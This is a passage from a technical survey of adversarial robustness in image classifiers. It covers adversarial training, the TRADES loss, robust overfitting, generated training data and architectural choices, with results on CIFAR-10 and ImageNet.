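These failures show that a flat or jagged region doesn't by itself make a network robust, but they don't contradict the claim that deep networks can represent robust functions. A flat region protects an image only if it contains every value that a permitted perturbation can produce. The function φ meets this condition on black-and-white digits because it acts directly on the pixels, where the limit on the attacker's changes is known. In a deeper layer, the designer also has to know how far a permitted change to the image can move the features. None of these designs establishes a limit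 on that movement, whereas layers with a fixed Lipschitz constant do.

The failures also do not rule out every use of the techniques. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions might improve robustness, but that anyone who claims this needs a strong adaptive evaluation to support it.

Some more recent designs have done better in such tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One ordinary compression model lost most of its apparent robustness when the attack used BPDA or no gradients. Models designed to reconstruct realistic-looking images lost little accuracy under the adaptive attacks. For one of them, PGD with the true gradient was the strongest attack or close to it, as expected without gradient masking. But at a budget of 16/255, approximate gradients sometimes worked better than true ones, so there may be some masking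 at large budgets.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a narrower defence, which misleads attackers who can only submit images and read the resulting scores. It held up better than two earlier defences against two adaptive attacks, one of which averages many outputs. Averaging removes random noise but not a consistent bias in the direction an attacker infers from the scores. An attacker who has the network's weights does not need those scores and could compute the gradient of the undefended network instead.

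## What does adversarial training do, and how far does it get?

Adversarial training needs no special architecture. It minimizes the loss on the worst version of each training image that an attack can find within the perturbation budget, rather than the loss on the original image. The method goes back to the 2014 experiment on MNIST. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that the competitive networks on RobustBench all rely on it.

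### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a single optimisation problem:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network. The outer minimization looks for weights that keep the loss low under that attack. If the value were close to zero, hardly any permitted perturbation could fool the network, including perturbations from attacks that nobody has invented yet. In practice, training only approximates the inner maximum, and only on the training images.

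One training step on CIFAR-10 works as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images, for example 128 of them, and move each to a random point within its budget of 8 levels.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD on each image, with steps of 2 levels.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small distance against this gradient and discard the perturbed images.

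When the same photograph comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point, and the network's weights have changed. Seven attack steps and one weight update take eight forward and backward passes through the network, while ordinary training takes one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold.

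### Why one bad perturbation is enough

The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all permitted δ. If a single δ* attains the maximum and g is smooth in θ, then the gradient of φ equals the gradient of g with δ held at δ*.

If g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, the attacker's best choice is δ = θ, which gives a maximum of φ(θ) = θ²/2. At θ = 3, φ is 4.5 and its slope is 3. With δ held at 3, g also has a slope of 3 in θ. If θ rises to 3.1, φ becomes 4.805, while g with the old δ becomes 4.8. The attacker gains only 0.005 by readjusting δ, because g is nearly flat in δ near its maximum.

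The theorem's conditions don't hold in practice, because ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD finds local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argued that training practically never lands exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the weight update at least lowers the maximum loss in that region. Ties are harder to handle, because if two perturbations are equally bad, a weight change that lowers the loss at one may raise it at the other. They concluded that any worst perturbation gives a weight change that lowers the maximum loss, but their proof shows only that the opposite change raises it. Their evidence that the method works is mainly that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in their experiments.

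Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training of very wide networks brings the loss under the chosen attack to within a tolerance t of the best robust loss available near the initial weights. The required width grows at least as fast as H¹⁶/t⁷ for H layers. With three layers and t = 0.1, that is about 4 × 10¹⁴ units, ignoring constants. The guarantee covers only the attack used in training, so training against a weak attack doesn't guarantee robustness to stronger ones.

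### When the inner search is too weak

In the example above, an attacker who stopped at δ = 1 would report a slope of 1 when the true slope is 3. With a real network, the consequences can be much worse, because training can lower the loss at the points the attack finds and leave it high everywhere else. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under a one-step attack | Under 20 steps of PGD |
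|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about the label, and a network can learn to use it. Researchers call this label leaking. The problem is less serious at small perturbation budgets, because a single step often lands near the point PGD would find.

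Researchers have kept trying to repair single-step training because it takes much less computation. Its characteristic failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly collapses during training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports tests on an 18-layer network. FreeAT, which reuses gradient computations to save time, reached 40.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 and 28.04% at 12/255, but 0.00% at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, a one-step method with random noise avoided collapse up to 16/255 but collapsed at 32/255. Adding a penalty prevented that collapse and kept robust accuracy at 3.46%, compared with 4.13% for ten-step PGD training.

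Even at 8/255, whether training succeeds can depend on chance. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With a guard against collapse, all four runs succeeded, and the 18-layer network averaged 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the best previously published fast method. Only multi-step training did better in the comparison, and it takes several times as much computation.

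### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the need for capacity

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and allowed perturbations of up to 0.3. Their PGD attack took 40 steps of size 0.01. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under a one-step attack. With adversarial training, it was 98.8% on clean images and 93.2% under the 40-step PGD attack. Running PGD for 100 steps with 20 random starts lowered accuracy to 89.3%.

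The 45.8% accuracy they measured on attacked CIFAR-10 images has held up well. RobustBench lists a network trained with this method at 44.04% under AutoAttack, whereas the accuracy of many of the special architectures fell to almost zero under stronger attacks. Still, the network misclassifies more than half of the attacked images.

Mądry and colleagues also varied the size of their networks. The smallest MNIST network had two filters in its first layer, four in its second, and 64 units after that. Small networks like this were accurate after ordinary training, but after training against PGD they assigned every image to the same class.

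Adversarial training can favor a network that gives the same answer for every image. A network that assigns each of ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image, and no attacker can raise it. A network that is right on clean images but confidently wrong on attacked ones has a higher adversarial loss. If a small network cannot represent anything better than these two, the constant answer gives it the lowest adversarial loss. As Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the network's size, the adversarial loss fell.

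On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but robust accuracy only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The experiment supports the claim that robustness requires more capacity than accuracy does, but it doesn't show that limited capacity was the main obstacle to robustness on photographs.

### The TRADES loss

PGD training puts all the weight on the attacked images. Zhang and colleagues wanted explicit control over how much clean accuracy a network gives up. They began by splitting the robust error, the share of images on which some permitted perturbation (including none at all) gives a wrong answer. An image counts either because the network already gets it wrong, or because the network gets it right and a permitted perturbation carries it across the decision boundary. Therefore

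robust error = natural error + boundary error.

For their main CIFAR-10 network, measured with PGD, this is 43.39% = 15.08% + 28.31%.

Gradient descent cannot minimize either count directly, since a tiny change in the weights usually leaves a count unchanged. For two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the sign of the score f(x) be the prediction. A smooth loss such as φ(z) = log₂(1 + e^−z) is always positive and is at least 1 whenever z ≤ 0. The average of φ(y·f(x)) is therefore at least as large as the natural error. If a perturbed image x′ is on the other side of the boundary from x, then f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0, so φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is also at least 1. Adding the two bounds gives the loss

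φ(y·f(x)) + max_{x′} φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ).

Zhang and colleagues called the method TRADES. For more than two classes, the usual version, which *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, also uses, is

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max_{x′} KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The weight β corresponds to 1/λ and is often 6. The attack has to start from x plus slight random noise, because the divergence is at its minimum at x and its gradient there is zero.

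The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards answers that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct. If a network in a two-class problem gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, the first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. A network that always outputs 0.5 has a first term of 0.693 and no divergence. With β = 1, the first network has the lower loss, 0.33 against 0.69. With β = 6, its loss rises to 1.46, while the second network's stays at 0.69.

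The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues tested an 18-layer network. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the conflict between accuracy and robustness with points on a line, divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always reach the next stripe. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. However, this example depends on classes that touch. Images of different classes in CIFAR-10 are separated by almost seven times the attack budget, so the conflict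 there must have another source, such as limited data or training that fails to find the right function. The conflict still appears in practice, since *VanillaBench* finds a loss of clean accuracy even when it compares networks with the same or similar architectures.

### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that TRADES's apparently large improvement over PGD training depended on when researchers stopped training. Longer training usually doesn't harm ordinary networks. In adversarial training, however, Rice and colleagues found that accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines, even as the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, which they called robust overfitting.

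On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. TRADES also overfitted, with robust accuracy falling from 55.9% to 49.4%. The original TRADES result came from an early checkpoint, but researchers had generally compared it with PGD networks trained to the end.

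Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training at its best point and reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. They picked the best checkpoint on the test set, which is a little unfair, but choosing it on 1,000 separate images made almost no difference on a smaller network (53.1% against 53.3%).

Other remedies worked less well than early stopping. On the smaller network, covering part of each image during training gave 51.2% at the end, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Penalizing large weights gave 44.8%. Larger networks still overfitted, though their best and final results both improved. Only training on additional images, combined with early stopping, brought a clear gain, to 59.8%.

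*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) approaches the problem through the weights. It found that as robust overfitting sets in, the adversarial loss becomes more sensitive to small random changes in the weights. The proposed remedy attacks the weights as well as the images:

min_w max_v (adversarial loss at weights w + v), with ‖v_ℓ‖ ≤ γ‖w_ℓ‖ in every layer ℓ.

After PGD has perturbed the images, one gradient step shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss most. The shift in each layer is at most about 0.5% of the norm of that layer's weights. Training computes its update at the shifted weights, applies it, and then removes the shift. This procedure adds about 8% to the training time. Random weight shifts of the same size have almost no effect.

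*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that perturbing an 18-layer network's weights during adversarial training raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%, but raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by only 2.6 points. The paper therefore attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting. It also reports that large weight perturbations reduce robustness.

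Fitting the training set robustly need not be harmful in principle. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that some networks have almost no adversarial training error and also do well on new attacked data, if the classes are well separated, the labels are reliable and the attack budget is small. If the target function is smooth enough, such a network needs only slightly more parameters than training examples. But Shi and colleagues constructed these networks by hand, and their proof gives no reason to expect that gradient descent would find them.

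### Unlabelled and generated images

More data helps even if it is unlabelled. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) first trains an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, uses it to label 500,000 more photographs, and then trains a second network on both sets with the TRADES loss. The ordinary classifier can supply the labels because it is accurate on clean images, even though it is not robust. The second term of TRADES needs no labels. The resulting network has a robust accuracy of 59.53%.

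Researchers next tried training on generated images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) found that mixing real images with even very crude ones, sampled from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, could improve robustness. With 100 million images from better generators, its largest network reached 66.10% robust accuracy.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept almost the same procedure but replaced the generator with a newer diffusion model, a type of model that makes pictures by gradually removing noise. This raised the best result to 70.69%. The diffusion model for CIFAR-10 had learned only from the same 50,000 training photographs, so the improvement did not come from new photographs.

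Wang and colleagues measured the effect of data with the network, loss and training time held fixed:

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With half a million generated images, robust overfitting disappeared, probably because training repeats each image less often. Without generated images, the network trains on every photograph 400 times. With 1 million, it trains on each generated image only about 14 times, and with 50 million it never trains on most of them. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains at the bottom of the table to the network's limited capacity.

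The quality of the generated images also matters. When the diffusion model took only five steps per image, the images differed clearly from real photographs on a standard statistical measure, and robust accuracy was 57.78%. That was still higher than with no generated images, but using 20 steps raised it to 63.35%.

### Where the gains came from

RobustBench lists the following results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the network names, the first number is the depth and the second is the width relative to a basic network.

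| Method | Year | WideResNet | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 2017 | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 28-10 | 500,000 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Generated images | 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Newer diffusion model | 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
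| Leader in April 2026 | 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The TRADES loss accounts for about half a point of the 9-point gain in the second row, and most of the rest probably came from stopping training at the right time. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compared TRADES with PGD training on networks of this size, using the best checkpoint of each. Under AutoAttack, PGD training scored 52.60% and TRADES 53.08%.

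Later changes to the loss have had similarly small effects. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every β from 2 to 8 gave robust accuracy between 62.3% and 63.4%. A 2024 variant of the divergence term reached 67.73% on RobustBench, compared with 67.31% for TRADES with the same architecture and number of generated images. Weight perturbation had a larger effect on TRADES without additional data, raising its robust accuracy from 53.08% to 56.17%, but it added only half a point with the unlabelled photographs.

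More data alone added about 10 points in the controlled comparison above. Larger networks also did better. With 100 million generated images, an 18-layer network reached 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 66.10%. Without additional images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14%, slightly less than the 18-layer network with them.

These contributions interact, because data makes other improvements possible. With 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues gained 3.6 points by training six times as long. Without the generated images, doubling the training time made the best result worse. The scaling laws behind the leading model describe how data, size and computation combine.

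### Penalizing the local shape of the network

A few methods train without attacked images and instead penalize some feature of the network's behaviour around each clean image. The simplest penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. When Zhang and colleagues tested a published version of this method, the network had 95.34% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. An ordinary network had almost the same clean accuracy, 95.29%, so the penalty may have changed very little. A small gradient at the image also does not guarantee a small one a few levels away.

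Three more elaborate versions are on RobustBench:

| What the objective encourages | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss that is nearly linear throughout the permitted region | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| A gradient that changes little after a short step (low curvature) | 18-layer ResNet | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Input gradients that resemble natural images (Jacobian-based) | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79% | 0.26% |

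Local linearisation bounds the loss on any perturbed image within the budget by the sum of three terms: the loss on the original image, the change that the gradient predicts, and the largest error in that prediction anywhere within the budget. Training keeps all three small. Unlike a linear model, the network can still change steeply between images.

The curvature penalty compares gradients at only two points, and the Jacobian-based objective controls only what the gradient looks like at the image. The results suggest that an objective works better the more thoroughly it searches the permitted region, though the different architectures make this comparison rough. Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between TRADES and an older method that penalized differences between a network's outputs on an image and on a copy with random noise. This penalty is much like the second term of TRADES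 but doesn't search for the worst case. The older method's accuracy under PGD was 0.15%, compared with 56.61% for TRADES.

### Objectives from 2025 and 2026

The basic losses used in adversarial training have changed little. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares only two, PGD-style training and TRADES, because both are widely used. Huang, Chen and Lin treat Wang and colleagues' recipe, which combines TRADES with diffusion-generated images, as the state of the art.

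*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives a replacement for the TRADES loss from bounds that link a training loss to the actual error. These bounds apply within a chosen family of functions, such as networks of a given design, whereas the TRADES bound considers all possible functions. The new loss beat a strong TRADES baseline by at least 0.6 points under AutoAttack in every setting tested. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-70-16, the gain was 1.12 points, and clean accuracy rose by 2.54 points.

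Huang and colleagues get a second use out of the diffusion model. Its middle layers encode what is in a picture, and a simple classifier built on them is more robust to small perturbations than an ordinary network, though well short of an adversarially trained one. Their objective adds a term to TRADES:

total loss = TRADES loss − λ · similarity(P(h(x′)), d(x)).

Here h(x′) is the classifier's internal representation of the attacked image, d(x) is the diffusion model's representation of the clean image with a little noise, and P is a small network that maps between the two representations. The classifier learns to give an attacked image a representation close to that of the original. Only training uses the diffusion model, so it doesn't slow classification. Huang and colleagues report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in addition to the gains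 from generated images.

### Attacks outside the training threat model

Adversarial training also protects against attackers who don't know the network's weights. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 64.2% accurate against seven-step perturbations computed on a separately trained copy, compared with 50.0% when they were computed on the network itself. Against perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network, its accuracy was 86.0%, only slightly below its accuracy on unperturbed images. The protection also holds for perturbations smaller than the training budget, but not for larger ones. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3.

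A change of norm is harder to withstand. With the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an attacker can change four colour values by 64 levels each, eight times the ℓ∞ limit. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations never includes such an image. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network kept good accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations as large as 4.5, enough to confuse people. But they measured this with PGD, and the network's thresholding filters can block the gradients PGD depends on, so its true robustness may be much lower. On CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues' rankings showed that a lead under ℓ∞ need not carry over to other norms.

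Adversarial training adapts easily to a different norm if the designer knows which one to expect. When trained on ℓ2 attacks instead of ℓ∞ ones, a model using Wang and colleagues' method reached 84.86% robust accuracy at the 0.5 budget and 95.54% clean accuracy.

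## Which architectures gain most from adversarial training?

The special architectures that failed under stronger attacks were meant to be robust by design. Other researchers have adversarially trained conventional networks to find which benefits most. Among networks of similar size, design changes have usually added less than 4 percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and up to about 9 on ImageNet.

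Most of these networks are residual networks, or ResNets, including the WideResNets at the top of RobustBench. A ResNet consists of blocks of two or three layers. If the layers in a block compute g(z) from an input z, the block returns z + g(z). The path that carries z around the layers is a shortcut, or skip connection. The blocks form three or four stages, and each new stage represents the image at a lower resolution.

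### Depth and shortcuts

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNets with up to 638 layers on ImageNet, using 30-step PGD:

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

The perturbation budget was 16 levels, four times the usual one for ImageNet, but the attack had to produce one randomly chosen class out of 1,000. That is much harder than causing just any error, so these figures cannot be compared with other ImageNet figures.

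Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy with adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy with ordinary training. Xie and Yuille concluded that 152 layers are still too few to fit attacked images. But a 638-layer network, with more than four times as many layers, gained only 4.5 points over the 152-layer one. Halving the number of images per weight update gave the 152-layer network 1.1 points without adding any layers.

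How a network normalises its values can matter more than its depth. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Attacked images produce different means and variances from clean ones, so statistics from a mixed batch suit neither. A 152-layer network trained on both kinds had 56.2% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD but 20.9% under 2,000. Training on attacked images alone gave 52.5% under 10 steps and 39.2% under 2,000. Xie and Yuille then trained on both kinds but normalised them separately, and accuracy under 2,000 steps was 38.3%.

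Shortcuts help explain why very deep networks can be trained adversarially. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, analysed wide networks with random weights. In a ReLU network without shortcuts, the average squared gradient changes by a factor of σ²/2 at each layer, where σ² measures the size of the weights. Careful initialisation makes this factor 1, which is enough for ordinary training to work in very deep networks. But adversarial training shrinks the weights, which lowers the factor. If it falls to 0.98, the squared gradient drops to about 5% of its original size after 152 layers, and to less than 0.0003% after 638.

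The factor is 1 + σ²/2 with shortcuts, so it cannot fall below 1. Kumano and colleagues proved that deep, narrow networks without shortcuts generally cannot be trained adversarially, whereas residual networks can.

Their theory also implies that wider networks lose less capacity during adversarial training. By one measure, the capacity of a network with L layers of N units is of order L − tL²/N after t steps. Doubling the depth doubles the initial capacity but quadruples the rate of loss, while doubling the width halves that rate. The analysis covers only early training, but in their experiments width also had a large effect on the robustness of fully trained networks.

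### Width

Mądry and colleagues found that much wider layers made a CIFAR-10 network only slightly more robust. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured clean accuracy and perturbation stability separately to find out why. Perturbation stability is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under every permitted change, whether or not that label is correct.

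They trained 34-layer WideResNets of three widths with TRADES, whose weight β sets the importance of stability, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD:

| Width | Clean accuracy, β = 6 | Stability, β = 6 | Robust accuracy, β = 6 | Best robust accuracy | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 48.01% | 9 |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 55.61% | 12 |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 56.43% | 18 |

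At the usual β of 6, the widest network was the most accurate but the least stable, and it was no more robust than the network half as wide. A larger β restored some of its stability and gave it a 0.8-point lead in robustness. Researchers had often tuned β on a small network and reused the value for a large one, which put wide networks at a disadvantage.

Wu, Chen and colleagues attributed the loss of stability to steeper functions. They proved that the gradient with respect to the input has an upper bound that grows with the square root of the network's width. From measurements during training, they also found that wider networks were generally steeper, which an upper bound alone would not establish.

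Robustness also depends on where the extra capacity is added. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained variants of WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each. They tested all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage. The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th.

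Narrowing the last stage from 10 to 4 worked about as well and saved even more parameters. Removing it gave a result 2 points lower than the standard network's. Huang, Wang and colleagues suggested that the early stages need capacity to fit attacked images, while the last stage affects the network's Lipschitz constant most directly because it is closest to the output.

Of two networks of nearly equal size trained with TRADES, the one with a narrow last stage reached 53.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.83% for the standard one. With 500,000 additional photographs, the difference was only 0.6 points, 61.56% compared with 60.96%.

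### Smooth activation functions

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero. Suppose a unit receives −0.01. Its slope is 0, so an attack that follows the gradient ignores the unit, even though a tiny change to the image could switch it on. The activation function SiLU, x/(1 + e^−x), looks much like ReLU from a distance but has no kink:

| Input x | Slope of ReLU | Slope of SiLU |
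|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 |

With SiLU, the gradient at the current image is a better guide to how the loss changes a short distance away. This should help the inner attack find harder examples and improve the weight updates.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, separated these two effects in a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They trained it with a one-step attack and tested it with 200 steps of PGD at a budget of 4 levels. In the first four rows below, the network computed its outputs with ReLU, and only the gradient calculations used the slope of a smooth substitute, parametric softplus.

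| Where the smooth function applied | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradients for the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradients for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both kinds of gradient | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| The whole network, with SiLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Better attack gradients account for only part of the benefit of a smooth activation function. Better weight updates contributed more, and using the smooth function throughout added a further gain. The total gain of 9.3 points exceeded the gain from tripling the depth, since a 152-layer ResNet with ReLU reached only 39.4%.

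A second test supports the idea that smoothness causes the gains. The activation function ELU is smooth only when its parameter α is 1. Raising α to 2 introduced a kink and lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points, while the same change in a version that stays smooth lowered it by 0.5. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gains, because a smooth function also gives the attacker better gradients.

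Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. On an 18-layer network under AutoAttack, the smooth function softplus was 2.3 points more accurate than ReLU, but SiLU did worse than ReLU, and its training error was 4.1 points higher. Xie and colleagues suspected the training settings, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to them.

In these experiments, the activation functions that made adversarial training easier also made the network more robust, whereas Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had suspected that ease of training and robustness conflict.

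### Combining the design rules

*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combined several such findings into a recipe for convolutional networks. The recipe's first rule concerns the ratio of channels to blocks, averaged over every stage except the last. The most robust networks in the paper's random search had averages between 7.5 and 13.5, while a standard ResNet-50 has 32. The paper's redesigned ResNet-50 has 5, 8 and 13 blocks in its first three stages, with 36, 72 and 140 channels, which gives ratios of 7.2, 9.0 and 10.8 and an average of 9.0.

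The second rule concerns the stem, the first part of the network, which reduces the image's resolution. It should do this gradually with overlapping filters, instead of cutting the image into separate patches. The third is to use SiLU and to add squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel according to the content of the whole image. Peng and colleagues added the changes one at a time and tested each version on ImageNet with 10 steps of PGD at a budget of 4 levels:

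| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| + new proportions | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| + new stem | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + SiLU | 62.02% | 39.65% |

With multi-step adversarial training, the full recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14% while adding only 2% more parameters. A larger WideResNet improved from 42.00% to 48.94% despite having 18% fewer parameters than before.

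On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and they almost disappeared for the largest network with the most data. The table gives the number of points each redesign added under AutoAttack:

| Network | No additional images | 1 million generated images | 50 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 3.51 | 3.45 | not tested |
| WideResNet-34-12 | 2.43 | 2.88 | not tested |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1.94 | 1.31 | 0.38 |

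The last figure is the difference between 71.07% and 70.69%, or 38 of the 10,000 test images, and another training run might well change it. More data did not shrink the gain for the two smaller networks, so network size seems to matter too. The choice of loss also affects the result. The first column uses PGD training, but with TRADES and no additional images, the redesigned WideResNet-28-10 gained only 0.31 points. The current leader on RobustBench is a larger WideResNet without these changes.

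### Vision transformers

A convolutional layer combines each point with its neighbours. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and uses attention to let every patch draw on all the others. Transformers at first seemed poorly suited to adversarial training. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, 2022) adversarially trained a small transformer called XCiT-S on ImageNet with the usual transformer recipe. It scored 28.70% under AutoAttack, compared with 35.51% for a ResNet-50 with a smooth activation function, although XCiT-S is more accurate after ordinary training.

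The problem was the training recipe, which relies on heavy data augmentation: blending images, pasting parts of one into another, erasing regions and distorting colours. Adversarial training already makes the images harder to learn, and the augmentation apparently made them too hard. Debenedetti and colleagues dropped the heavy augmentation, raised the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training, and penalized large weights more strongly. These changes added 13.1 points, enough to overtake the ResNet.

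*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) made a closer comparison by giving three networks of similar size the same training. ViT-S is a standard transformer, ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network, and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S uses convolutions but, like a transformer, cuts the image into large patches and keeps the same resolution throughout. The full recipe started from an ordinarily trained network, used heavy augmentation, and ran six times as long.

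| Network | Basic training | Basic training, convolutional stem | Full recipe, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 37.6% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 33.5% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 34.4% | 48.1% |

With basic training, the transformer was 5.3 points behind ConvNeXt-T but level with the convolutional network that shares its layout, so the layout probably caused its poor start more than attention did. Better training and a convolutional stem reduced the gap with ConvNeXt-T to 1.4 points. Against ℓ2 attacks, which were not used to train any of the networks, the final transformer was ahead by 50.4% to 48.4%. With basic training, the stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks surprisingly far, from 28.9% to 40.2%, but barely changed its ℓ∞ accuracy.

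Training different architectures identically can still favor one of them. When Peng and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with a one-step recipe designed for ResNets, its robust accuracy was 10.5%, about a third of ResNet-50's. Their comparisons with more successful transformers use figures from other papers, where the training differed.

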